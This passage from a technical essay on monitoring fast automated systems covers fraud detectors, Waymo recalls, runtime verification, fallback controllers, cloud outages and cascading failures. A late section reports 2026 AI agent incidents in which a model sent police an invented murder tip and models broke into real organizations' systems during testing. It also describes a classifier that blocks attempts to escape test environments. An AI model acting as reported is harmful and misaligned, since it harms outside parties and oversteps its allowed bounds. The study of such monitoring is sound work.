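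OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, tests methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs on a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In its 2023 results, the network's plain confidence score had an AUROC of about 85 percent (guessing scores 50) on pictures very different from the training set, such as close-ups of textures, but only 76 percent on new categories that resembled the old ones. One well-known distance method scored 55 percent on the similar categories. In 2024 Kai Xu and colleagues reached about 97 percent on the very different pictures and 81 percent on the similar categories with a method called SCALE. When they set the threshold so that SCALE classified 95 percent of one group correctly, whether familiar or unfamiliar pictures, it still misclassified about 17 percent of the other group in the test with very different pictures and 60 percent in the test with similar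 categories.

These scores are only a rough guide to what the payment service could expect, because detectors have improved since and the tests used photographs, not payments. They do suggest that unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when they look ordinary, and thieves work hard to make their payments look that way.

### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose the payment service gets a much better detector than these, one that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar payments with a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent. One payment in 100,000 is unfamiliar, or 8,640 of the day's 864 million. The detector catches 8,208 of these, but it also flags 1 percent of the familiar payments, or about 8.64 million. That makes roughly 8.65 million alarms a day, or 100 a second, and only about one in 1,050 is for an unfamiliar payment.

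In general, if *π* is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

When *π* is tiny, the fraction of alarms that are correct is close to *πd*/*f*. Raising the detection rate *d* from 95 to 100 percent therefore hardly helps, but cutting the false-alarm rate *f* tenfold makes that fraction almost ten times larger. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

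The operator can raise the threshold to cut false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar payments. The table assumes that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar payments follow two bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, the detector has an AUROC of about 99.75 percent.

| False-alarm rate | Unfamiliar payments caught | Alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Unfamiliar payments missed a day |
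|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 43.2 million | 1 in 5,050 | 86 |
| 1% | 95% | 8.65 million | 1 in 1,050 | 432 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 871,000 | 1 in 124 | 1,630 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 91,600 | 1 in 18 | 3,460 |
| 0.001% | 38% | 12,000 | 1 in 3.6 | 5,320 |

If each alarm takes ten seconds to review, the 1 percent setting would need about 3,000 reviewers a day. At 0.01 percent, 32 reviewers could handle the alarms, but four in ten unfamiliar payments would pass without one.

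The same detector is far more useful for noticing a change that affects many payments. Suppose a new kind of payment starts to make up 1 percent of traffic. The alarm rate nearly doubles, from 100 a second to about 194, and after a minute there are some 5,600 more alarms than usual. If false alarms are independent, chance would normally move a minute's count by only about 77, so an operator can trust a jump this large even though no single alarm is reliable.

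### Whether such detection can be learned

Benchmarks test detectors on unfamiliar inputs that researchers have collected, but detectors in use also receive inputs that no benchmark includes. Theorists have asked whether any training method can guarantee good results on these inputs. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied this question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, using the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Under this framework, a task is learnable if some method, given enough examples, will very probably come close to the lowest achievable error in every situation the task allows. They found a condition that every learnable detection problem must satisfy and used it to prove that several kinds of detection problem are not learnable.

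Suppose all the payments in the training data are for $1 to $1,000. The unfamiliar payments that come later might all be above $1,000, or they might be a new type of fraud for $400 to $500. The best detector is different in each case, but the training data are the same, so they can't be used to decide which detector to choose.

Fang and colleagues note that some conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice, for example if engineers know something about what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data suffices for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount needed can vary with the case. Several of the negative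 results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition, and Garov and Chaudhuri provide learning methods for the cases that meet it. This improves the theory, but an operator who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell how much data is enough.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss most of a model's mistakes. Suppose the fraud model misjudges 20 percent of unfamiliar payments and only 0.1 percent of familiar ones. Each day it would misjudge 1,728 unfamiliar payments and about 864,000 familiar ones, so the detector would flag only 0.2 percent of these mistakes. It would also flag 6,912 unfamiliar payments that the model had judged correctly.

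Joris Guérin and colleagues made this objection in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) and argued that monitors should look for the model's errors instead. That goal is better when the operator can soon find out which answers were wrong. With card fraud, finding out may take weeks, because customers have to notice the theft and report it.

Unfamiliar inputs also deserve more attention than their share of the errors suggests. The operator can measure the 0.1 percent error rate before release and budget for it, but nobody can measure the rate for a kind of payment that doesn't exist yet. A thief who finds a new kind that the model approves will repeat it as often as possible.

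### What to do with a flagged input

The service could refuse every flagged payment. At the 1 percent setting, this would turn away about 8.64 million ordinary payments a day. If each is worth $50 and the lost profit is 5 percent of that, as in the earlier example, shops would lose $21.6 million a day. The 8,208 unfamiliar payments caught are worth about $410,000 in total, so refusing would lose more money than it saved even if all of them were fraudulent.

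A person takes far longer than the allowed 50 milliseconds to review a payment, so the system has to give a provisional answer that the reviewer can only correct later. Human review works best for decisions that are rare, valuable and reversible.

The service could apply a simpler rule immediately, for example approving a flagged payment only if it is under $100 and the customer has used the shop before. The rule will catch less fraud than the model does on familiar payments, but engineers can read and test its limits. This is probably the best default for the payment service, since the rule would apply to only 1 percent of payments, most of them ordinary.

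The remaining choice is to slow down. The service could ask the customer to confirm a payment by phone, and a car can reduce its speed. But slowing down helps only if something uses the extra time. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi, on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected flood water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed, but the water was impassable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, covers the resulting recall of 3,791 vehicles.

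### Operational design domains

Makers of driverless cars specify part of a car's operating limits in its operational design domain, the set of conditions they designed it to drive in, such as particular roads, speeds, times of day and weather. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes a description of the domain for each company that holds a permit.

Some of these conditions are easier to enforce than others. A map can keep a car off freeways, but keeping it off flooded roads requires a forecast or a car that recognises floods. After the April incident, Waymo changed its maps and added weather restrictions to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, while it worked on a permanent fix.

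Road works caused more persistent trouble. Cones, closed lanes and fast traffic are each familiar, but a freeway construction zone combines them in ways that vary from night to night. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. An out-of-distribution detector might help with a failure of recognition, but it would not correct wrong priorities.

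Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, but its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California then barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide and filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The same day, it filed a second recall for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

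Narrowing the domain is a reliable fallback because the car no longer has to recognise the difficult situation, but it rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

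In the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state's utilities regulator, its cars met dark traffic signals from about noon without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number, and remote workers took longer to answer. The software made the cars wait for an answer, so some stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or return them to the depot.

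Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) counts 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The total is therefore an upper limit on how many times cars waited that long at dark signals.

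The effects on the city are clearer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, because the cars were still in the streets.

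A dark traffic light was not a new kind of input for these cars. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said of the blackout, "This is not an edge case", since California often loses power. Waymo had planned for a car that was unsure about a dark signal, but not well enough for hundreds of such cars at the same time. An operational design domain that describes the conditions around one car wouldn't reveal that gap.

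The case also raises the question of what a car should do while it waits for an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for the "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. Stopping in an intersection until somebody answers would be a poor choice for that condition.

### When every car asks for help at once

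Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often cars ask for help. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often this happens, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

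If each car sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the fleet keeps 25 workers busy on average. If the requests are also independent, the number of workers needed at any moment typically varies by about five, so a staff of 70 looks extremely safe. But if a blackout causes 829 cars to send a request every five minutes, those cars alone need 83 workers, and cars in other cities still need help. The staff of 70 is then too small because the requests are no longer independent when one power cut triggers many of them.

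More staff would help, but the surge in requests grows with the fleet. Waymo has instead reduced the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark traffic signals with fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in confirmation requests triggers an alert. One person's decision can replace thousands of confirmations, but a mistake can affect every car in the region, so the company needs to check that decision more carefully than any single confirmation.

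These remedies are specific to power cuts. On 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm and caused traffic jams, and the company again paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). San Francisco's agencies want operators to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and cover every kind of emergency.

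The payment service could exhaust its reviewers much faster. At the 0.01 percent setting, 32 reviewers across three shifts can just keep up with about one alarm a second. If a new kind of payment suddenly makes up 1 percent of traffic, the detector raises another 60 alarms a second, and each minute of such payments gives the reviewers almost an hour's work. The service therefore needs a limit on queue length and a second fallback for when the queue is full. It could apply its simple rule to the excess payments and send reviewers a small sample of them. Once the reviewers identify the new kind of payment, they can write one rule to cover it.

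## Monitoring a system that acts faster than people can

While reviewers work out what a new kind of payment is, the service goes on making 10,000 decisions a second. The response time *T* in the earlier formula for wrong decisions has three parts, the times it takes to detect the problem (*t*₁), diagnose it (*t*₂) and intervene (*t*₃). If *a* is the number of wrong actions per second, which is *r* × *p* in that formula, the total before a stop is

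*W* = *a* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃).

If a defect makes every decision wrong, the rate of wrong decisions, *a*, is 10,000 a second. The system then makes 1.8 million wrong decisions during a three-minute detection delay and another 15 million during a 25-minute repair.

Saving a minute at any stage avoids the same 600,000 decisions, so the operator usually gains most by shortening the longest stage. Diagnosis time counts only if staff wait for a diagnosis before they act. An operator who stops the service first and investigates afterwards removes *t*₂ from the sum, but will sometimes stop a healthy service.

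### What a monitor can decide

A runtime monitor has a record only of what the system has done so far, but many of the rules it checks concern everything the system will ever do. Bollig's *Runtime Verification* (2026) therefore allows a monitor three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The monitor may return true or false only if every possible continuation of the record would give the same answer, so those verdicts are permanent.

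The rule that the service must never approve a payment above a customer's limit is an example of what computer scientists call a safety property. The monitor returns false at the first breach, but it can never return true, because the next payment might break the rule. If the rule is instead that a particular refund must eventually reach the customer, the monitor returns true when the refund arrives. Until then it can't return false, because the refund might still come.

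For some rules, no record, however long, can show whether the system is complying. Suppose a service must keep reloading its list of stolen cards, with no stated interval. A long gap doesn't prove a breach, because the next reload might still come, and a thousand reloads don't prove compliance, because they might stop. The usual remedy is to add a deadline, such as "The list is never more than ten minutes old." This is a safety property, so a monitor with a clock can report a breach as soon as the ten minutes are up. The deadline then becomes part of the detection delay, and the service screens six million payments in those ten minutes.

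Checking rules one at a time can also delay a verdict. Suppose a refund must eventually reach the customer's account, and no refund may go to a closed account. If the customer closes the account before the refund arrives, neither rule is broken yet, but the service can no longer obey both. Separate monitors for the two rules would both remain inconclusive. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) analyse this effect in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* and prove that a step-by-step method of evaluating combined rules gives the right verdicts, provided its simplification step is powerful enough.

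The monitor must also be able to observe the fault. Bollig compares small systems in which an error is hidden from the observer. In one, the visible record after an error is identical to a healthy record, so no monitor could detect the error. In another, a visible sign always follows, but there is no limit on how long it takes to appear. Errors caused by an empty list of stolen cards are similarly hidden, since each wrongful approval looks like a correct one until a cardholder complains.

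Preventing a breach is harder than noticing one. According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor which works by blocking the system can enforce only safety properties. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine this result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The payment monitor can block an approval but can't stop time from passing, so blocking alone won't prevent a missed 50-millisecond deadline. Engineers would have to give the monitor an action of its own, such as sending a refusal after 45 milliseconds.

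### Checking before, afterwards or by sample

An operator can check each decision before it takes effect, check the log later, or check a sample. The table compares these choices for the payment service, assuming that a simple check takes two milliseconds of processor time and a thorough one takes one second.

| Method | Delay before detection | Cost | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple check on every decision before the reply | None | 20 processors, and 2 of the 50 milliseconds allowed | Faults that the rule doesn't describe |
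| Simple check on every decision, once a minute | Up to a minute, plus processing | 20 processors, with no delay for customers | Up to 600,000 decisions before each check |
| Thorough check on one decision in 1,000 | Until the sample includes a wrong decision | 10 processors | About 1,000 wrong decisions on average |

Checking first is the only one of these methods that can stop the first wrong decision. But every payment must then pass through the checking program, and if that program crashes, the operator must either let payments through unchecked (failing open) or block them (failing closed). Checking afterwards avoids that risk and can use slower data, such as the shop's own records. Checking afterwards works best where the operator can reverse a decision. A bank can return the money for a wrongly approved payment, but by then the goods may have left the shop.

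If the operator examines a share *s* of all decisions, each wrong decision has probability *s* of being in the sample, so on average 1/*s* wrong decisions occur before the sample includes one. This number doesn't depend on throughput or on how common the fault is, but the time needed to reach it depends on both. If a system processes 10,000 payments a second and the operator examines one decision in 1,000, a defect that spoils 1 percent of payments produces 1,000 wrong decisions in ten seconds. A defect that spoils one payment in a billion takes more than three years to produce as many.

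Operators can also watch totals, such as the number of refused payments or the number of alarms from a detector of unfamiliar payments. Suppose the service normally refuses 3 percent of payments, or 300 a second, and this number varies by about 17 by chance. To keep false alarms rare, the monitor raises an alarm when refusals exceed the normal number by five times that variation. A defect that wrongly refuses 1 percent of payments adds about 97 refusals a second and sets off the alarm in less than a second.

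A defect that wrongly refuses one payment in 100,000 takes about nine days to set off the same alarm, by which time it has refused about 77,000 payments. It is a thousand times rarer but takes a million times longer to detect, because excess refusals grow in proportion to time while chance variation grows with the square root of time. Detection would take even longer in practice, since refusal rates also change with the hour and the season. Totals therefore catch large faults quickly, but the operator needs to check individual decisions to catch rare ones.

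### Handing control to a simpler controller

An alarm has no effect until a person or a program responds to it. In the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha, software responds by transferring control to a simpler program. Engineers have since used the design in flight control and spacecraft.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and it can be as complex as its designers like because safety doesn't depend on it. A high-assurance controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module monitors the system's state and the high-performance controller's proposed actions, and switches to the high-assurance controller when those actions would be unsafe. The high-assurance controller needs only to keep the system safe or bring it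 back to safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't need to match the high-performance controller's abilities.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the fallback controller. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards an obstacle and its fallback controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car can travel another 6 metres before it starts braking. The module must therefore switch at least 46 metres from the obstacle. If it switches later, the car may not stop in time, even if engineers have thoroughly verified the fallback controller.

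On a wet road that halves the braking force, the distance rises to 86 metres. A module that can't distinguish wet roads from dry ones has to use 86 metres all the time, so on dry roads it will often take control from a controller that was operating safely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) discusses this trade-off. Switching conditions that engineers calculate in advance are quick to check but can be too cautious. Some newer designs use several fallbacks instead of one, or calculate the conditions while the system runs. The module also needs a rule for handing control back. If the same distance triggers both switches, control may flip back and forth, so the return should require a wider margin.

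The two controllers may still fail together. If both rely on a camera that shows the obstacle 90 metres away when it is 30 metres away, the module won't switch to the fallback, which wouldn't brake in time anyway. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls for a safety case that covers shared sensors, power, processors and timing, and shows that the module detects hazards early enough.

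In the payment service, the fraud model could be the high-performance controller, and the fallback could be the simple $100 rule already suggested for flagged payments. Suppose the owner can bear a loss of $10 million from one malfunction. The service handles about $500,000 a second, so if a switch takes two seconds, the module must start switching when suspect approvals reach $9 million. Unlike a stopped car, which is usually safe, the simple rule would still approve some fraud and refuse some honest customers, so Simplex would limit the rate of loss without ending it.

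### How long detection, diagnosis and repair have taken

Cloudflare and Amazon published detailed timelines of three outages in late 2025. Prince covers Cloudflare's outage of 18 November, which involved an oversized file, and Cloudflare (2025) covers the one on 5 December, which involved a faulty settings change. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, covers the outage that began on 19 October. A race condition removed the network address of a widely used database, and a failure followed in the load balancers, which spread requests across servers. The last column gives the number of payments the imaginary service would process in the same time.

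| Failure | Detection | Diagnosis | Repair | Total to main fix | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November | 3 min | 2 h 6 min | 53 min | 3 h 2 min | 109 million |
| Cloudflare, December | 3 min | 22 min, including repair | See diagnosis | 25 min | 15 million |
| Amazon, database address | 50 min, including diagnosis | See detection | 1 h 47 min | 2 h 37 min | 94 million |
| Amazon, load balancers | 1 h 22 min | 2 h 44 min, including repair | See diagnosis | 4 h 6 min | 148 million |

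The totals count time up to the main fix, but some services took longer to recover. In November, Cloudflare's last affected services returned to normal at 17:06, more than five and a half hours after the outage began.

Cloudflare's automated tests and alerts worked quickly both times. In November, detection took less than 2 percent of the time to the main fix, so a perfect alarm would have reduced the payment service's 109 million decisions by 1.8 million. The December failure began within seconds of a change, which engineers could reverse. In November, errors appeared 23 minutes after the change and then came and went, which probably explains much of the longer diagnosis. Staff first investigated errors in a storage service.

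They also reduced the damage before they knew the cause. At 13:05 they made two important services bypass the new proxy, and by 13:37 they were confident that the faulty file was responsible. This supports preparing interventions that don't depend on a diagnosis.

Four timings from two companies are a small sample, and they all come from conspicuous failures, in which customers got error messages or lost connections. If a payment service returned wrong but plausible answers, its alarms would have much less to detect, and the first delay could easily be the longest.

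### When monitoring adds to the failure

Monitoring tools use the same processors and networks as the system they watch. During the November outage, Cloudflare's debugging tools automatically attached extra information to each unexpected error. The outage produced so many errors that attaching this information used a lot of processor time and slowed responses to customers.

The payment service could have the same problem. Suppose handling a payment takes one millisecond of processor time and recording an unexpected error takes five more. With one error in 10,000 payments, recording adds 0.05 percent to the load. If every payment fails, it adds 500 percent. A cap of 100 detailed reports a second would limit the extra load and still leave engineers plenty to read. After the outage, Cloudflare planned to stop error reports from overwhelming its systems.

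Cloudflare's public status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, also failed by coincidence on the day of the outage. This led some engineers to think that an attacker was targeting both systems. Most customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel couldn't get in, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was down.

While Amazon was recovering from the database failure, its load balancers' health checks, which remove servers that seem broken, began removing healthy ones. The checker had put new servers into use before their network settings arrived, so healthy servers alternately failed and passed their checks, and the checker kept removing and returning them. This extra work slowed the checker, and the delays triggered an automatic switch away from whole groups of data centers, which removed still more capacity. At 09:36 engineers disabled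 the switch, and healthy servers came back into use.

A health check that can return only "healthy" or "broken" will report "broken" even when the check itself is at fault. Operators can add a third result, "inconclusive", which is already used in runtime monitoring. If 100 servers each had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing in a given minute, 20 failures in the same minute would be so unlikely that a shared cause is a much better explanation. When that many fail together, the checker should mark the result as inconclusive, keep the servers in use and alert an engineer. Amazon is taking a related approach by limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can remove.

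Customers' complaints are also a form of monitoring, and Amazon lost part of it for almost three hours, when customers could not open or view support cases. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a component that looks up customers' accounts began returning invalid responses. The site could bypass this component if it failed to respond, but had no protection against invalid responses.

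### People as supervisors

An alarm is useful only if a person can respond to it. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The payment service makes 20,000 to 260,000 decisions in that time, and its supervisors would have a harder task than the drivers because they would also need to work out what had gone wrong.

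Watching for rare events is tiring even when the task is simple. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report occasional double steps. They missed about 16 percent of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. The supervisor of a reliable system has far less to find. The payment service makes 288 million decisions per shift, so at an error rate of one in a billion, its supervisor would see a wrong decision about once every three or four shifts.

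Adding alarms creates a different problem, alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore them. For a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded the monitors of 461 patients in a hospital's intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Audible alarms sounded 187 times per bed per day, or about once every eight minutes. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that about 89 percent were false. The study didn't measure how staff responded, but these are the conditions in which alarm fatigue develops. The detector of unfamiliar payments would create far worse conditions at its 1 percent setting.

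### Market events that end before anyone notices

Stock prices provide a large record of events too fast for people to react to. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012, final version 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched prices from 2006 to 2011 for movements of more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten consecutive steps in one direction. They found 18,520, or about 12 per trading day. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) gives a similar rate for US stocks.

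Johnson and colleagues note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, noticing and reacting to a signal takes at least a second. They found that the distribution of event sizes changed as events became shorter than a second. They took this as evidence of a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, where many programs use the same few strategies and move prices abruptly.

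Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) later disputed that explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They examined 5,140 events from four volatile months and traced about 68 percent to intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader buy or sell quickly on one exchange without searching the others for a better price. They blamed market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges.

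Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found 5,529 mini flash crashes in large US stocks in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60 percent of them, a single order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5 percent. A person could have placed such an order, so these crashes didn't require programs reacting to each other. The data recorded times only to the nearest second, which is coarse for events this short.

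*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used much finer timestamps and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, among 100 heavily traded stocks in each year. However, 444 of the 2021 events occurred in one airline's shares on a single day of frantic trading, so the totals exaggerate the increase. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began, which suggests that the main cause was a brief shortage of orders to trade against.

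The critics have better evidence about what caused these events, and human traders may have started many of them, but a human supervisor could not have stopped them. The events that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds on average, less time than a chess grandmaster needs to see a checkmate. The effects could last longer. In about 30 percent of the events that Braun and colleagues studied, the price had reversed less than a fifth of its movement after dozens of further trades.

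### Slow detection of mistakes by AI agents

In several AI agent incidents disclosed in 2026, the long delay was in noticing that anything had happened, even though agents take seconds over each step and so might seem easier for people to supervise.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, as Lund reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The agent had instructions to make up sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* (2026). Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The police told the public on 9 October. O'Mara's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* (2026) reports that the tip carried a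 spam flag, which probably limited the harm.

The incident gave ordinary monitors little to detect. One web form caused no crash and no jump in any total, and the agent was roughly following its instructions. A single false tip involves few wrong actions, but the delay would matter more in a large group of agents. If 1,000 agents each made one such mistake a day, they would make 60,000 in 60 days.

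Anthropic found some more serious incidents by searching old records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review found that three Anthropic models had compromised three organizations' systems. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected to the internet. Because OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, how long the incidents went undetected depended partly on when Anthropic decided to look for them.

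A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At one minute per transcript, 4,000 people would need a year to read them all. Software can search that many, but people still have to decide what it should look for, and the search happens only after every action in the transcripts has taken effect.

Anthropic has since added checks that run before an action. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Agents are well suited to this kind of check because they are slow. A half-second check would take ten times the payment service's deadline, but it adds only a tenth to an agent's five-second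 step. The classifier covers the kind of incident Axios reported. To stop a false police tip, an operator would probably need another rule, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent under test sends information to a real organization.

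## Tracing how one failure spreads through a system

Checking an AI agent's action before it takes effect can stop a mistake, but once a mistake gets through, other people and programs act on it. If a payment service wrongly approves a payment, the shop ships the goods, the warehouse orders more, and the customer may no longer have enough money for rent. The total damage depends on how many further failures each failure causes.

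### A simple model of spread

Let *R* be the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes (a capital letter, because *r* already stands for throughput). One initial failure causes *R* others on average, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

The expected total is 2 when *R* is 0.5, 10 when *R* is 0.9, and 100 when *R* is 0.99. Small changes in *R* matter most near 1. Reducing *R* from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the expected total, while reducing it from 0.50 to 0.49 lowers the total by only 2 percent. When *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until nothing is left to fail.

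The average is a poor guide to the size of any single cascade. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent rare events do, and *R* is 0.99, just over half of all cascades stop after one or two failures. The average is 100 because a few cascades are very large. An operator could easily see two or three tiny incidents in a row and conclude that failures in this system don't spread.

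The model also treats *R* as fixed, which is wrong for overload. Suppose each of the payment service's 100 servers can handle 120 payments a second, 20 more than its normal load. If 16 servers fail, the other 84 each handle 119 payments a second and no more fail. A seventeenth failure raises the load to 120.5 payments a second and overloads all 83 remaining servers at once. *R* was zero for the first 16 failures and 83 for the next, so the early failures would not have revealed the danger.

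The model also leaves out common-mode failures. It doesn't represent time or recovery either, so it can't describe a system that stays overloaded even though every part works.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for that last condition, an overload that sustains itself after the event that triggered it has ended.

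In their example, a website sends a database 280 queries a second, and the database can answer up to 300 promptly. If the site gets no answer within a second, it sends the query once more. A network fault then cuts the connection for ten seconds. When the connection returns, the delayed queries arrive in a burst together with their retries, and the database falls behind. Its answers now take longer than a second, so the site sends every query twice, which makes 560 a second. The database works at full speed, but its answers arrive too late for the site to use, so users get nothing. Even with the network restored and no machine broken, the overload can continue until somebody reduces the traffic.

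Because the site doubles every query, the database can catch up only once user demand falls below 150 queries a second, so a slight reduction would not help. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this rule. A system is sure to recover if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the failure can multiply the work or shrink the capacity.

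The payment service fails this test. It can handle 12,000 payments a second, but if banks try each payment up to four times, it is certain to recover only when the normal load is below 3,000. Its normal load is 10,000. Passing the test would take more than three times as many servers, so its owner would probably accept the risk, as most operators do. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90 percent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which is ten times its capacity.

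Crashes can also keep a service from recovering after traffic drops. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because the few servers that have restarted must handle all of it and crash again. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy at any moment, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second for the service to recover.

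Bronson and colleagues' list of causes includes retries, caches, slow error handling and the way load balancers behave. Marc Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, thought the list was good but far from complete. Most of the listed causes are features that engineers add to make a system faster or more reliable.

### How retries multiply

Retries can start an overload without any fault in the system. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients retry them a second later, when another 10,100 new requests arrive. The server then receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The total grows by 100 every second, and rejections take up a growing share of the server's work.

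When several layers of software all retry, this gets much worse. For example, a shop's terminal, its bank and the payment service might each try up to four times before giving up. If the account database is too overloaded to respond, the terminal sends four requests to the bank. The bank sends four requests to the payment service for each of those, and the payment service queries the database four times for each request it receives. A single purchase therefore sends 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries to a database that is already overloaded. Four attempts is a reasonable choice for the programmer of any one layer, who may not know how often the other layers retry.

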